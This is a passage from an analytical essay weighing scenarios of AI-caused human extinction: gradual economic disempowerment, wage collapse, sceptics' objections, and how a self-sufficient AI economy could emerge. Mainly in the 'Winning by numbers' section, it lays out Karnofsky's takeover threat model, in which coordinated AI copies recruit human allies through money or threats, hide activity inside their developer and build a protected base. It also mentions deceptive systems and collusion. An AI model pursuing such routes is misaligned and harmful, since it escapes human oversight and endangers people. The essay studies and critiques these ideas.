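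Fixing one part of the problem can also make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they now depend on the government for money. The government no longer depends on their taxes, so it has one less reason to listen to them. If it also regulates AI-made media to protect public debate, it gains power over what citizens hear about the government. Giving voters more direct control would not help much if AI-made media had already changed what they wanted. A country that refuses to automate may become poorer and weaker than its rivals.

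This is a good argument that several safeguards could fail together, but it is weaker as a forecast because it doesn't establish that the harmful effects would outweigh the corrective ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in the paper only makes matters worse. The scenario also leaves out the possibility that public attitudes can turn against a technology and slow its spread.

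### Critch's unintended deaths

Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures rather than a sequence of events, but Andrew Critch has written out such a sequence several times. In the earliest version, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

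Each company pursues something like maximum output. For a long time people benefit from very cheap goods, so courts that judge companies by consumer welfare find no harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

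Critch tells the story again with engineers automated before managers, and once more with banks and regulators that try to keep up. In that third version, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch argues that competition drives the outcome no matter who takes each step, so correcting or shutting down a single AI system or company would not prevent it.

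In the unintentional scenario in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend them, many come to see them as slaves, and some countries grant them legal rights, including the right to run for office. In 2030 robots enter the workforce as legal persons, and they soon make up most of the world's producers, consumers and voters. Solar panels come to earn more than crops in one region after another. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining people die of hunger or pollution. Robots also kill violent protesters "as pests", which seems inconsistent with a scenario that is supposed to involve no intent to kill.

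The starvation follows fairly easily once robots hold most of the votes and the wealth, but human legislators and courts must first give them both. Some countries might do so out of affection for robots and guilt about owning them. It is hard to see why nearly all would, let alone by the early 2030s.

Critch offers another motive in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He divides industry into a machine economy, which includes mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, and a human economy, which includes agriculture, healthcare and education. He expects the machine economy to grow and the human economy to decline because 1–10% of people will tolerate this and gain power from it, until they die too. Some would be selfish or short-sighted, while others would welcome AI as humanity's successor, an attitude Critch calls "successionism". He calls the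 process "industrial dehumanization" and gives it a 50% chance of causing extinction, in addition to a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first human-level AI systems. The last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

Critch bases his evidence for successionism on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he guesses that between 1% and 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. AI developers are an unusual group, and even if the figure held for everyone, at least 90% of people would want to live. His argument therefore requires the minority to gain enough power to override the majority. This could happen if AI concentrates power in its owners' hands, but extinction would then be less accidental than in the 2021 version.

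### From lost influence to death

The step from losing influence to dying is the weakest part of the slow-displacement view. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep a good standard of living, perhaps a better one than today's, while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Only the second threatens lives, and Kulveit and colleagues explain less about why the first would lead to it than about how people would lose influence. They write in their summary that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction" because it would be global and permanent and because human flourishing takes substantial resources. David Krueger, a co-author, is much less guarded in comments reported by Woodhouse in *The Slow Way*, where he puts the chance of extinction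 above 50% and expects disempowerment to take about five years.

The literature contains four routes to death. The most carefully argued is that wages fall below the cost of staying alive. Matthew Barnett, who also co-wrote the complaint that doom stories are unfalsifiable, sets out the economics in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. The argument uses a standard formula for output:

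Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is aY/L. If AGI can do any job, each new AI worker adds to L. When labour grows much faster than capital, each worker has less capital to use and the wage falls. Even if capital grows as fast as labour, land does not, so output grows more slowly than labour and the wage still falls unless technology improves fast enough to offset this.

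In a purely human economy, wages would eventually stop falling because workers would starve and the survivors would become scarcer and better paid. AI removes this floor because wages could fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. But he does not expect people to starve, because they may have income other than wages. Others do not separate low wages from starvation in this way. For example, a flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and leaves the question of other income to those who manage the risk.

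AI companies might also outbid people for land and energy, making food unaffordable even for those with some money. Kulveit and colleagues describe this mechanism but don't estimate how much land or energy the machines would need. As a rough guide, the formula implies that if labour accounts for 60% of output, capital for 30% and land for 10%, and technology doesn't improve, labour and capital must both grow about a thousandfold to halve the wage. The pressure would be greater if food production had no good substitute for land. Barnett expects land and energy to become the main constraint only in the long run, once technology nears its physical limits, which he believes are still far away. That timing fits poorly with Critch's forecast that the last people will die by 2050.

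Critch mostly asserts the environmental route, in which machines poison or use up what people need. Neither of Critch's stories gives a quantity of pollution or a rate at which oxygen or water disappears. The claim about incentives is reasonable, since a company run by and for machines would have no use of its own for clean water. But Critch doesn't work out whether industry could grow large enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable within a decade or two.

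The remaining route is neglect by states that no longer need their people, and it has the best historical evidence. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the wealth.

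The comparison shows that rulers with an independent income can let very many children die, but that they may also choose not to. Eibl and Hertog trace this choice largely to what rulers think will keep them in power. The people of Equatorial Guinea did not die out, but a state with AI soldiers and workers would need its people even less than Equatorial Guinea's rulers did. Drago and Laine mention extinction in only a couple of sentences, as the "absolute worst case", and most of their argument concerns poverty and a permanent ruling class.

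### A worker against a fifty-cent machine

Whether the wage argument holds depends on how little machine labor costs. Suppose a machine can do an hour of any work for $0.50. No employer would pay a fully replaceable person more than that, so 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year, would earn at most $1,000. That is $95 below a poverty line of $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, and another 190 hours at $0.50 would close the gap. At $0.10 an hour, reaching the line would take 10,950 hours, which is more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

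Restrepo (2025) reaches a related result in *We Won't be Missed*, using a formal model of an economy with AGI. In the long run, wages settle at the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, meaning what that computing power could earn doing something else. This could be more than $0.50. If computing power is scarce and valuable, a person whose work frees some of it for other uses could earn a good wage. The model also implies that labour's share of income can shrink towards zero even if wages don't fall, because output keeps growing with computing power. A falling labour share is therefore evidence of relative disempowerment, but it does not show that workers are getting poorer.

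The worker's survival also depends on more than the wage. Robots might make food so cheap that $1,000 buys plenty, or competition for land might make it so expensive that $1,000 buys very little. Beyond prices, three things could break the inference from low wages to death:

- *Capital.* About $22,000 invested at 5% a year would yield $1,095 without any work. Many of the world's poorest people own nothing like this.
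- *Transfers.* Paying $1,095 a year to all eight billion people would cost about $8.8 trillion, less than a tenth of the world's present output. An economy transformed by AI could easily afford it, if those who controlled the money were willing to pay.
- *Work that only people can do.* A carer whose clients insist on a human and pay $10 an hour would earn $20,000 in the same 2,000 hours.

*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the third possibility, with a "relational sector" as a candidate for what stays scarce. Restrepo's model also leaves room for some work that only humans do, provided it isn't essential for growth. Drago and Laine reply that parents would still want human teachers to look after their children, but nobody with money would have an incentive to fund the schools. Their reply is strong if ordinary people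 have no income except wages. If people also receive dividends or transfers, they can pay the teachers themselves.

Near-term projections are much less extreme than the fifty-cent machine. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% below where they would have been without AI. Wages in other jobs grow faster than they would without AI. But in the simulations by Korinek and Suh that inspired a chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before it is complete. Rising wages today would therefore be as consistent with a later collapse as with a harmless outcome.

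### Comparative advantage, property and votes

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, people still gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at and trading the results. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it guarantees only some gain from trade, which may be too small to buy food. The worker in the example gains from having a job but remains below the poverty line. The better economic objection is that faster innovation could raise wages by more than competition from AI lowers them. Barnett considers this plausible for many years after AGI arrives.

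Owning property protects people better than having a job. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people vastly better off, since people also have income from investments and other sources. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the question. But their point exposes a gap in Critch's story, because automating a company does not take it away from its owners. If its AI systems serve the shareholders, the company can be as efficient as any rival and still pay dividends, and shareholders will spend some of that money on food.

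Supporters of the slow-displacement view disagree about whether ownership would last. Drago and Laine think that money will buy more than ever because it will buy superhuman labour, so today's owners could become a permanent aristocracy. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even owners would stay in charge, since markets may become too fast and complex for them to follow. They cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who consider whether people might become too weak to defend their property rights. They also cite Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its head start.

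If human owners keep control, some people survive, however badly the owners treat everyone else. Extinction through economic displacement therefore requires the owners to lose their means of survival too. In the English example, the aristocrats lost much of their power but generally did not starve.

Votes could protect people who own nothing. Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it discovered oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. They warn that few countries are as well governed as Norway. Kulveit and colleagues add that an AI-run security service could detect and stop protests before they put any pressure on a government, so people might still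 be able to vote but have no way to enforce the result.

Jedlička thinks this underestimates how people react. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although large technological changes have often led to organised resistance and conflict. People may also act on what they expect AI to do well before it happens. Opposition might fail or turn violent, but it would change the course of events. For years, most people would still have votes, savings and jobs that mattered, and a threat to the food supply would give them a strong reason to use them.

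These protections are weakest across borders. Drago and Laine point out that governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens. A farm labourer in a poor country with no AI industry may have no shares, no claim on the taxes that AI companies pay elsewhere and no vote in the countries that collect them. If wages collapsed and food prices rose, many such people could die while citizens of richer countries lived well. The slow-displacement argument supports that outcome better than it supports extinction, which would also require shareholders and voters in the richest countries to lose control of food and land.

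## The sceptical case that intelligence does not bring control

The fast and slow views both assume AI that can do nearly all human work, and the fast view adds that this ability would let AI take control. Some sceptics think present methods will not produce the systems the scenarios need. Others accept that very capable systems may come but deny that intelligence would give them power over people. Many sceptics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, or helps the companies that build it.

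People often treat these claims as one, but each could be true without the others. A critic could expect superintelligence within five years and still think that courts and armies would contain it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams writes that belief in imminent superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic may therefore be right about the speed but still misjudge where AI is heading.

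### Whether present methods are enough

The computer scientist Cal Newport replied to the Anthropic researchers within two days with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, in which he tries to identify which machines they fear. A large language model (LLM) produces text and cannot act by itself. An LLM-powered agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly sends the model a description of its goal and situation, carries out whatever the model suggests and records the result. Millions of software developers use such agents every day. Newport notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents.

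Newport thinks the danger lies in a narrow class of agents. Developers give these agents hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, put few or no limits on their actions, and leave them running for days without supervision. He says the agents behind the summer's break-ins belong to this class. He argues that companies could stop building such agents with almost no loss of projected revenue.

Newport's larger claim is that nobody knows how to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that many key innovations are missing and that simply scaling up LLMs "won't be nearly enough". AI companies hope that their models will find these innovations themselves. Newport dismisses this as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

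The account of the dangerous agents is the stronger part of Newport's argument, because it replaces a vague fear with engineering choices that a company can reverse. Long unsupervised runs may be harder to give up than Newport suggests, though, since they are useful for much more than hacking. The forecast has less support, because a sixty-year-old idea can still be correct, and people can measure whether AI speeds up AI research.

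METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and this estimate led the *AI 2027* team to change its dates. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

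Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can do little to narrow the range. But all of these estimates are above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

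The finding also bears on the argument of a more careful sceptic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan objected that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, that automation may not speed up progress, and that faster progress does not necessarily lead to further acceleration. He cites software development as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

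He also points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and reaches similar ideas. METR's estimate, published two months later, counts against this worry in at least one field, because the index measures what new models can do rather than how much code or how many papers people produce. The estimate does not undermine Narayanan's main point, because a doubled pace is far from an explosion and he expects people to keep the parts of research that nobody can specify as a task.

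The other striking evidence comes from mathematics. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which contains a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or 440 years of one person's full-time work. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

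Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as "not without controversy". According to a Live Science report that month, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can originate ideas, but it is still strong evidence that agents from one of the companies Newport criticises can do intellectual work at the highest level.

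Neither result is much evidence of strategic skill. A proof is either valid or not, a checker can easily reject a bad step, and nobody is trying to mislead the solver. Someone planning to seize power faces opponents who hide information and change their behaviour, and may get only one attempt. METR's estimate has a similar limit, since it covers well-specified tasks. The evidence bears even less on physical action, because neither the benchmarks nor the proof required building or moving anything. But a lack of evidence for strategic skill is only weak evidence that the skill is missing, especially as tests are falling behind. On November 20 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

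### Intelligence without power

Toby Walsh argues in Information Age that, even if superintelligence arrives, the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. The machine would need planning permission to turn the planet into paperclip factories. If it got permission, the public would object, interest groups would go to court and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. Walsh sees data centres as a present-day version of the story, and people are increasingly resisting them.

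This friction is real, but it slows a project most when the project needs permission from people who don't want it. In *AI 2027*, rival governments want the factories and waive the rules themselves. Outside the scenario, local opposition to data centres has grown, but companies are still building them very quickly because investors and governments want them.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They expect the economic transformation to take decades because each stage has its own speed limits.

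Narayanan and Kapoor also break intelligence down into capability and power, where power means the ability to change one's environment. People became powerful largely by making tools. They argue that it is therefore misleading to compare AI with an unaided human, and that it should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

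That comparison assumes that people can trust the AI they use. In the fast-takeover stories, the government's most capable tool is the system that is deceiving it. People who rely on a deceptive AI may be easier to defeat than people with no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger if people also have reliable systems, even somewhat weaker ones, to check the most capable one.

A related argument is that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. No amount of thought reveals information that nobody has recorded, and some events depend so much on chance that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. This is a good reply to stories in which the machine foresees everything, but an attacker only has to be stronger than its opponents. Hernán Cortés, who was far from omnipotent, brought down the Aztec empire with steel, gunpowder, an epidemic and many local allies. His advantages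 did not include superior intelligence, so the case supports Walsh's distinction, but it also shows that a moderate advantage in power can be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claim. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreeing with them about jobs but worrying far more about AI's risks. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that slow adoption protects workers but gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that turned against its developers, because the system would not have to wait for businesses to adopt it either.

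In his September note, Narayanan argues that people can stay in control as long as they oversee AI development at enough points. He thinks they could lose control under "full" recursive self-improvement, which involves no people. He still doubts that this would lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI. But this version of the sceptical case depends on whether companies keep people involved, which they have yet to decide. OpenAI has written that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

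### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI no smarter than people could defeat humanity if it were numerous enough. He imagined a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and asked how many copies its developer could run.

The calculation starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations and that each copy would then need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The number of copies that could run at once is

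N = C / (r × T)

where C is the computing used for training, r is what one copy uses per second, and T is the number of seconds the copies run. Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 317 million years. The computing that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google.

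The number of copies depends on how quickly the developer can use that much computing. If training took 100 days, a developer that kept the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once. One reader objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the model. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it worked. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips, and do research to make themselves cheaper to run.

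His inputs are much less certain. He was describing a system built around 2036, and his running cost was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. For a present-day comparison, *Over eight months of progress in two* offers a speculative figure of about 10²⁷ operations for training Anthropic's Mythos. The effect on the result is large:

| Training compute | Operations per second per copy | Copies for one year |
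|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | About 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | About 32 million |
| 10²⁷ (a guess for Mythos) | 10¹⁴ | About 320,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | About 32,000 |

The bottom row amounts to a small city rather than a rival civilisation. But it counts only the computing from one training run, and a large company has more chips than that. No one knows how much computing a system with fully human abilities would need. The argument holds up fairly well after a tenfold reduction, but after a 10,000-fold reduction the AI would depend on growing quickly before anyone stopped it.

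Running more copies of an AI also does not increase its output in proportion. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer make research only four times faster. More copies help most when a problem can be split up and a computer can check the pieces, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, which could be a serious weakness against a varied opponent.

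Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would want to overthrow humanity and would coordinate to do so, to ask what would happen next. Readers questioned whether systems built for different purposes would share a goal. He answered that this seemed at least reasonably likely if developers trained them all in very similar ways. If they did not share a goal, what would matter is the size of the largest group that could cooperate, which might be far smaller than the total number of AIs.

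Karnofsky must also explain how the AI workforce in this calculation could gain power, since people could attack the buildings that house its servers or switch the servers off. His answer is that the AIs would set up a protected base. They would recruit human allies with money, threats or promises, and the allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names. Or the AIs might hide their activity inside the company that runs them. From the base they would make money, design weapons and build robots until they could win an open conflict.

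This is a better answer to Walsh than the paperclip machine, because people would officially own the property and the AIs would not ask permission to take over. It also makes a forecast like Newport's less reassuring, since the danger no longer depends on superintelligence. But each step requires more than a large number of AIs. They would also need recruits who keep quiet, and people or robots to do all the physical work. Karnofsky shows that a very large population of AIs would be a formidable opponent, but he is less convincing on how it would get from rented servers to a place that no government could shut down.

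### Hype, distraction and motive

Critics who argue that talk of doom serves AI companies give accounts that are hard to reconcile. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Newport thinks many of them are sincere. He blames their recklessness mainly on a belief that humanity's fate depends on winning the race, though he allows that OpenAI's interest in selling shares may have added pressure. If leaders believe their own warnings, those warnings are not a sales trick, though their companies might be more dangerous than ones run by cynics.

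In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha argues that terms like "super intelligence" distort how people understand computer systems, misdirect public concern and derail policy. Sinha's example is a speech at the United Nations in September 2026, in which President Trump proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it "wins". This is a good example because the same idea that frightens safety researchers can persuade a government to develop AI faster.

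A month of alarming headlines does not show whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, which depends on how people and legislators behave. People can worry about future deaths and about surveillance or lost jobs now. The concerns can even lead to the same rules. Someone who fears extinction could support both Newport's call for companies to stop running unsupervised agents with hacking tools and Narayanan's suggestion to regulate closed-loop self-improvement.

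The better version of the complaint is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They give the example of nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as far as it did because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They write that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that hostile states can match the leading models within months. The harms of drastic measures are serious, but how much harm is acceptable depends on how likely the catastrophe is, so this objection cannot replace the arguments about methods and power.

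A company may profit from a warning that is true, just as a drug company may profit from an accurate account of a disease. Critics have interests too, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book. A speaker's motive is a good reason to discount a claim when there is no other way to judge it, but it matters less once outsiders can examine the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it judged that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating, and that its models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. A company inflating its own importance would be expected to overstate that acceleration.

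The economics writer Noah Smith, who works outside the AI companies, has changed his mind for reasons that others can check. In early 2023 he argued that LLMs would not destroy humanity because all they could do was talk. Three years later, in an essay that Asia Times reprinted, he explained that he had grown more worried because he had not foreseen that LLMs would write and run code. He now worries most about a terrorist using AI to design viruses and hack into automated laboratories.

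Smith accepts only part of the takeover view. He thinks the self-sufficient economy that a takeover would need is still some way off. He also considers a scenario in which AI-written farm software stops working and people starve, but ranks it lower because rival companies' systems could probably repair the damage. He has given up much of the argument from limited methods but kept part of the separate argument about power.

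### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. They were surprised that many readers moved towards their view after GPT-5 disappointed, because one product is weak evidence about a trend over decades. By the same standard, one spectacular proof is not enough reason to abandon their view.

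They offer some tests of their view. Their 2025 essay predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but expects these two predictions to fail. If the persuasion prediction failed, that would matter most here, because most routes to power depend on human allies. A research loop that kept accelerating after people had left it would also count against their belief in external bottlenecks.

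Newport does not name a result in his posts that would change his mind, but his claim implies one. If LLM agents produced the kind of innovation he says is missing, with little human help, he could no longer treat their contribution to AI research as a fairy tale. The innovation would have to be a new method that makes later systems much more capable, rather than another gain on existing benchmarks.

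Some findings would also weaken the takeover view. The case for a rapid jump to superintelligence would be much weaker if AI did most of the work at leading companies for several years and progress did not speed up further. Karnofsky's argument would be weaker if human-level systems were so expensive to run that developers could afford only thousands of copies, or if systems from different developers reliably exposed one another's plots, even when they had good opportunities to collude and believed nobody was watching.

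## Could AI run an economy without human workers?

An AI that killed its human workforce too early would soon lose its electricity, chips and repairs. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* makes this point about transformative AI (TAI) with long-term goals, which must survive to pursue them. A system without long-term goals might destroy itself along with its victims, as some human killers do, but it would also have less reason to gather resources.

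To survive human extinction, an AI therefore needs a self-sufficient economy first. RAND researchers writing in Scientific American likewise list the ability to survive without people as one of the requirements for an AI to cause extinction. *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* imagines a secretly hostile group of AIs that already controls every leading AI lab, and argues that even then "the hard part" would be automating the economy rather than killing people.

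Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR whose estimates Karnofsky used, proposed a precise version of the milestone in January 2026. She asks whether AI systems, together with their chips, robots and supporting industry, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This would require physical equipment as well as skill. If people still did the repairs at a power station, there might be no robots to take over, even if an AI had the skill to repair it.

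In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be able to run an economy without human workers. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

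### The jobs that machines would have to take over

An economy run by AI would at first only have to keep existing equipment running. To grow, it would also have to mine raw materials, make chips and construct buildings.

| Task | What it includes | Where people are hardest to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Running and repairing power stations and grids, and building new ones | Faults in scattered equipment |
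| Mining | High-purity quartz for silicon, and metals for everything else | The last few manual jobs at each remote site |
| Chipmaking | Turning quartz into wafers and etching circuits onto them | Unwritten knowledge of particular machines |
| Transport | Moving ore, fuel and parts between sites | Loading, unloading and dealing with breakdowns |
| Construction | Factories, data centres and roads | Varied work on unfinished sites |
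| Repair | Fixing all of the above, including the robots | Cramped spaces and delicate handwork |

Many of these difficulties stem from the difficulty of building good hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly without crushing it. Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots come close to matching this. He also worries about durability, because a prototype may run for an hour or two on its battery and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Cotra thinks poor control is a bigger obstacle than poor hardware. If she is right, better AI would quickly make existing robots much more useful.

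The work is also spread across many places. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams. A robot might do 99% of the work at each site, but Lee points out that a person must still be nearby for the other 1%. He expects companies to accept this arrangement because a simple robot bolted to the floor and a human helper often cost less than a humanoid robot that can do the whole job.

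Chipmaking depends on knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge beforehand, because chip plants are already struggling to meet demand. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. This is plausible only if the AI's existing chips and power supply last long enough for it to learn.

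### The case for rapid growth

Progress in software does not remove these obstacles. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence about bottlenecks to AI progress. A fast takeover also needs factories and robots to multiply quickly.

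A supplement to *AI 2027* models its scenario on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In the scenario, they switch to making robots, which then build better factories. The team guesses that a million superintelligences could manage this conversion about five times faster than people managed the wartime one. The supplement bases its growth rate on a rough comparison with a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The factory itself probably weighs well under a million tons, judging by the weight of the Empire State Building, so it would produce more than its own weight in vehicles each year.

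Forethought, a research organisation, calls this process an "industrial explosion". *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) considers how much more human workers could produce under AI direction, as well as what robots could do. It uses living things as a guide to the fastest possible doubling times. Readers argued that the paper could underestimate both the gain in workers' output and the maximum speed of growth, because the best workers may be many times better than average and evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest design.

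*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes the mines, steelworks and power stations that the car-factory comparison leaves out. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each one holds. He applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. He found that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. He assumes no new technology except the AI and robots that replace workers.

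*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a longer version of the calculation, gives the annual growth rate g under different conditions. Output doubles in about 0.69 / g years. If machinery runs for its present hours, g is 0.56 and output doubles in about 15 months. If it runs around the clock, as in an emergency, g is 0.79 and output doubles in less than 11 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, doubling takes just over two years at present hours. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is in the same range.

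Today's economy grows much more slowly than an automated one could, mainly because it cannot manufacture workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks, so investors would have a strong incentive to build more. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds that production without people needs fewer offices, canteens and driver's cabs, which could raise the growth rate further.

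The first doubling would be the slowest, because the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, energy output takes about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13% of GDP in the robot economy doubles total output in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

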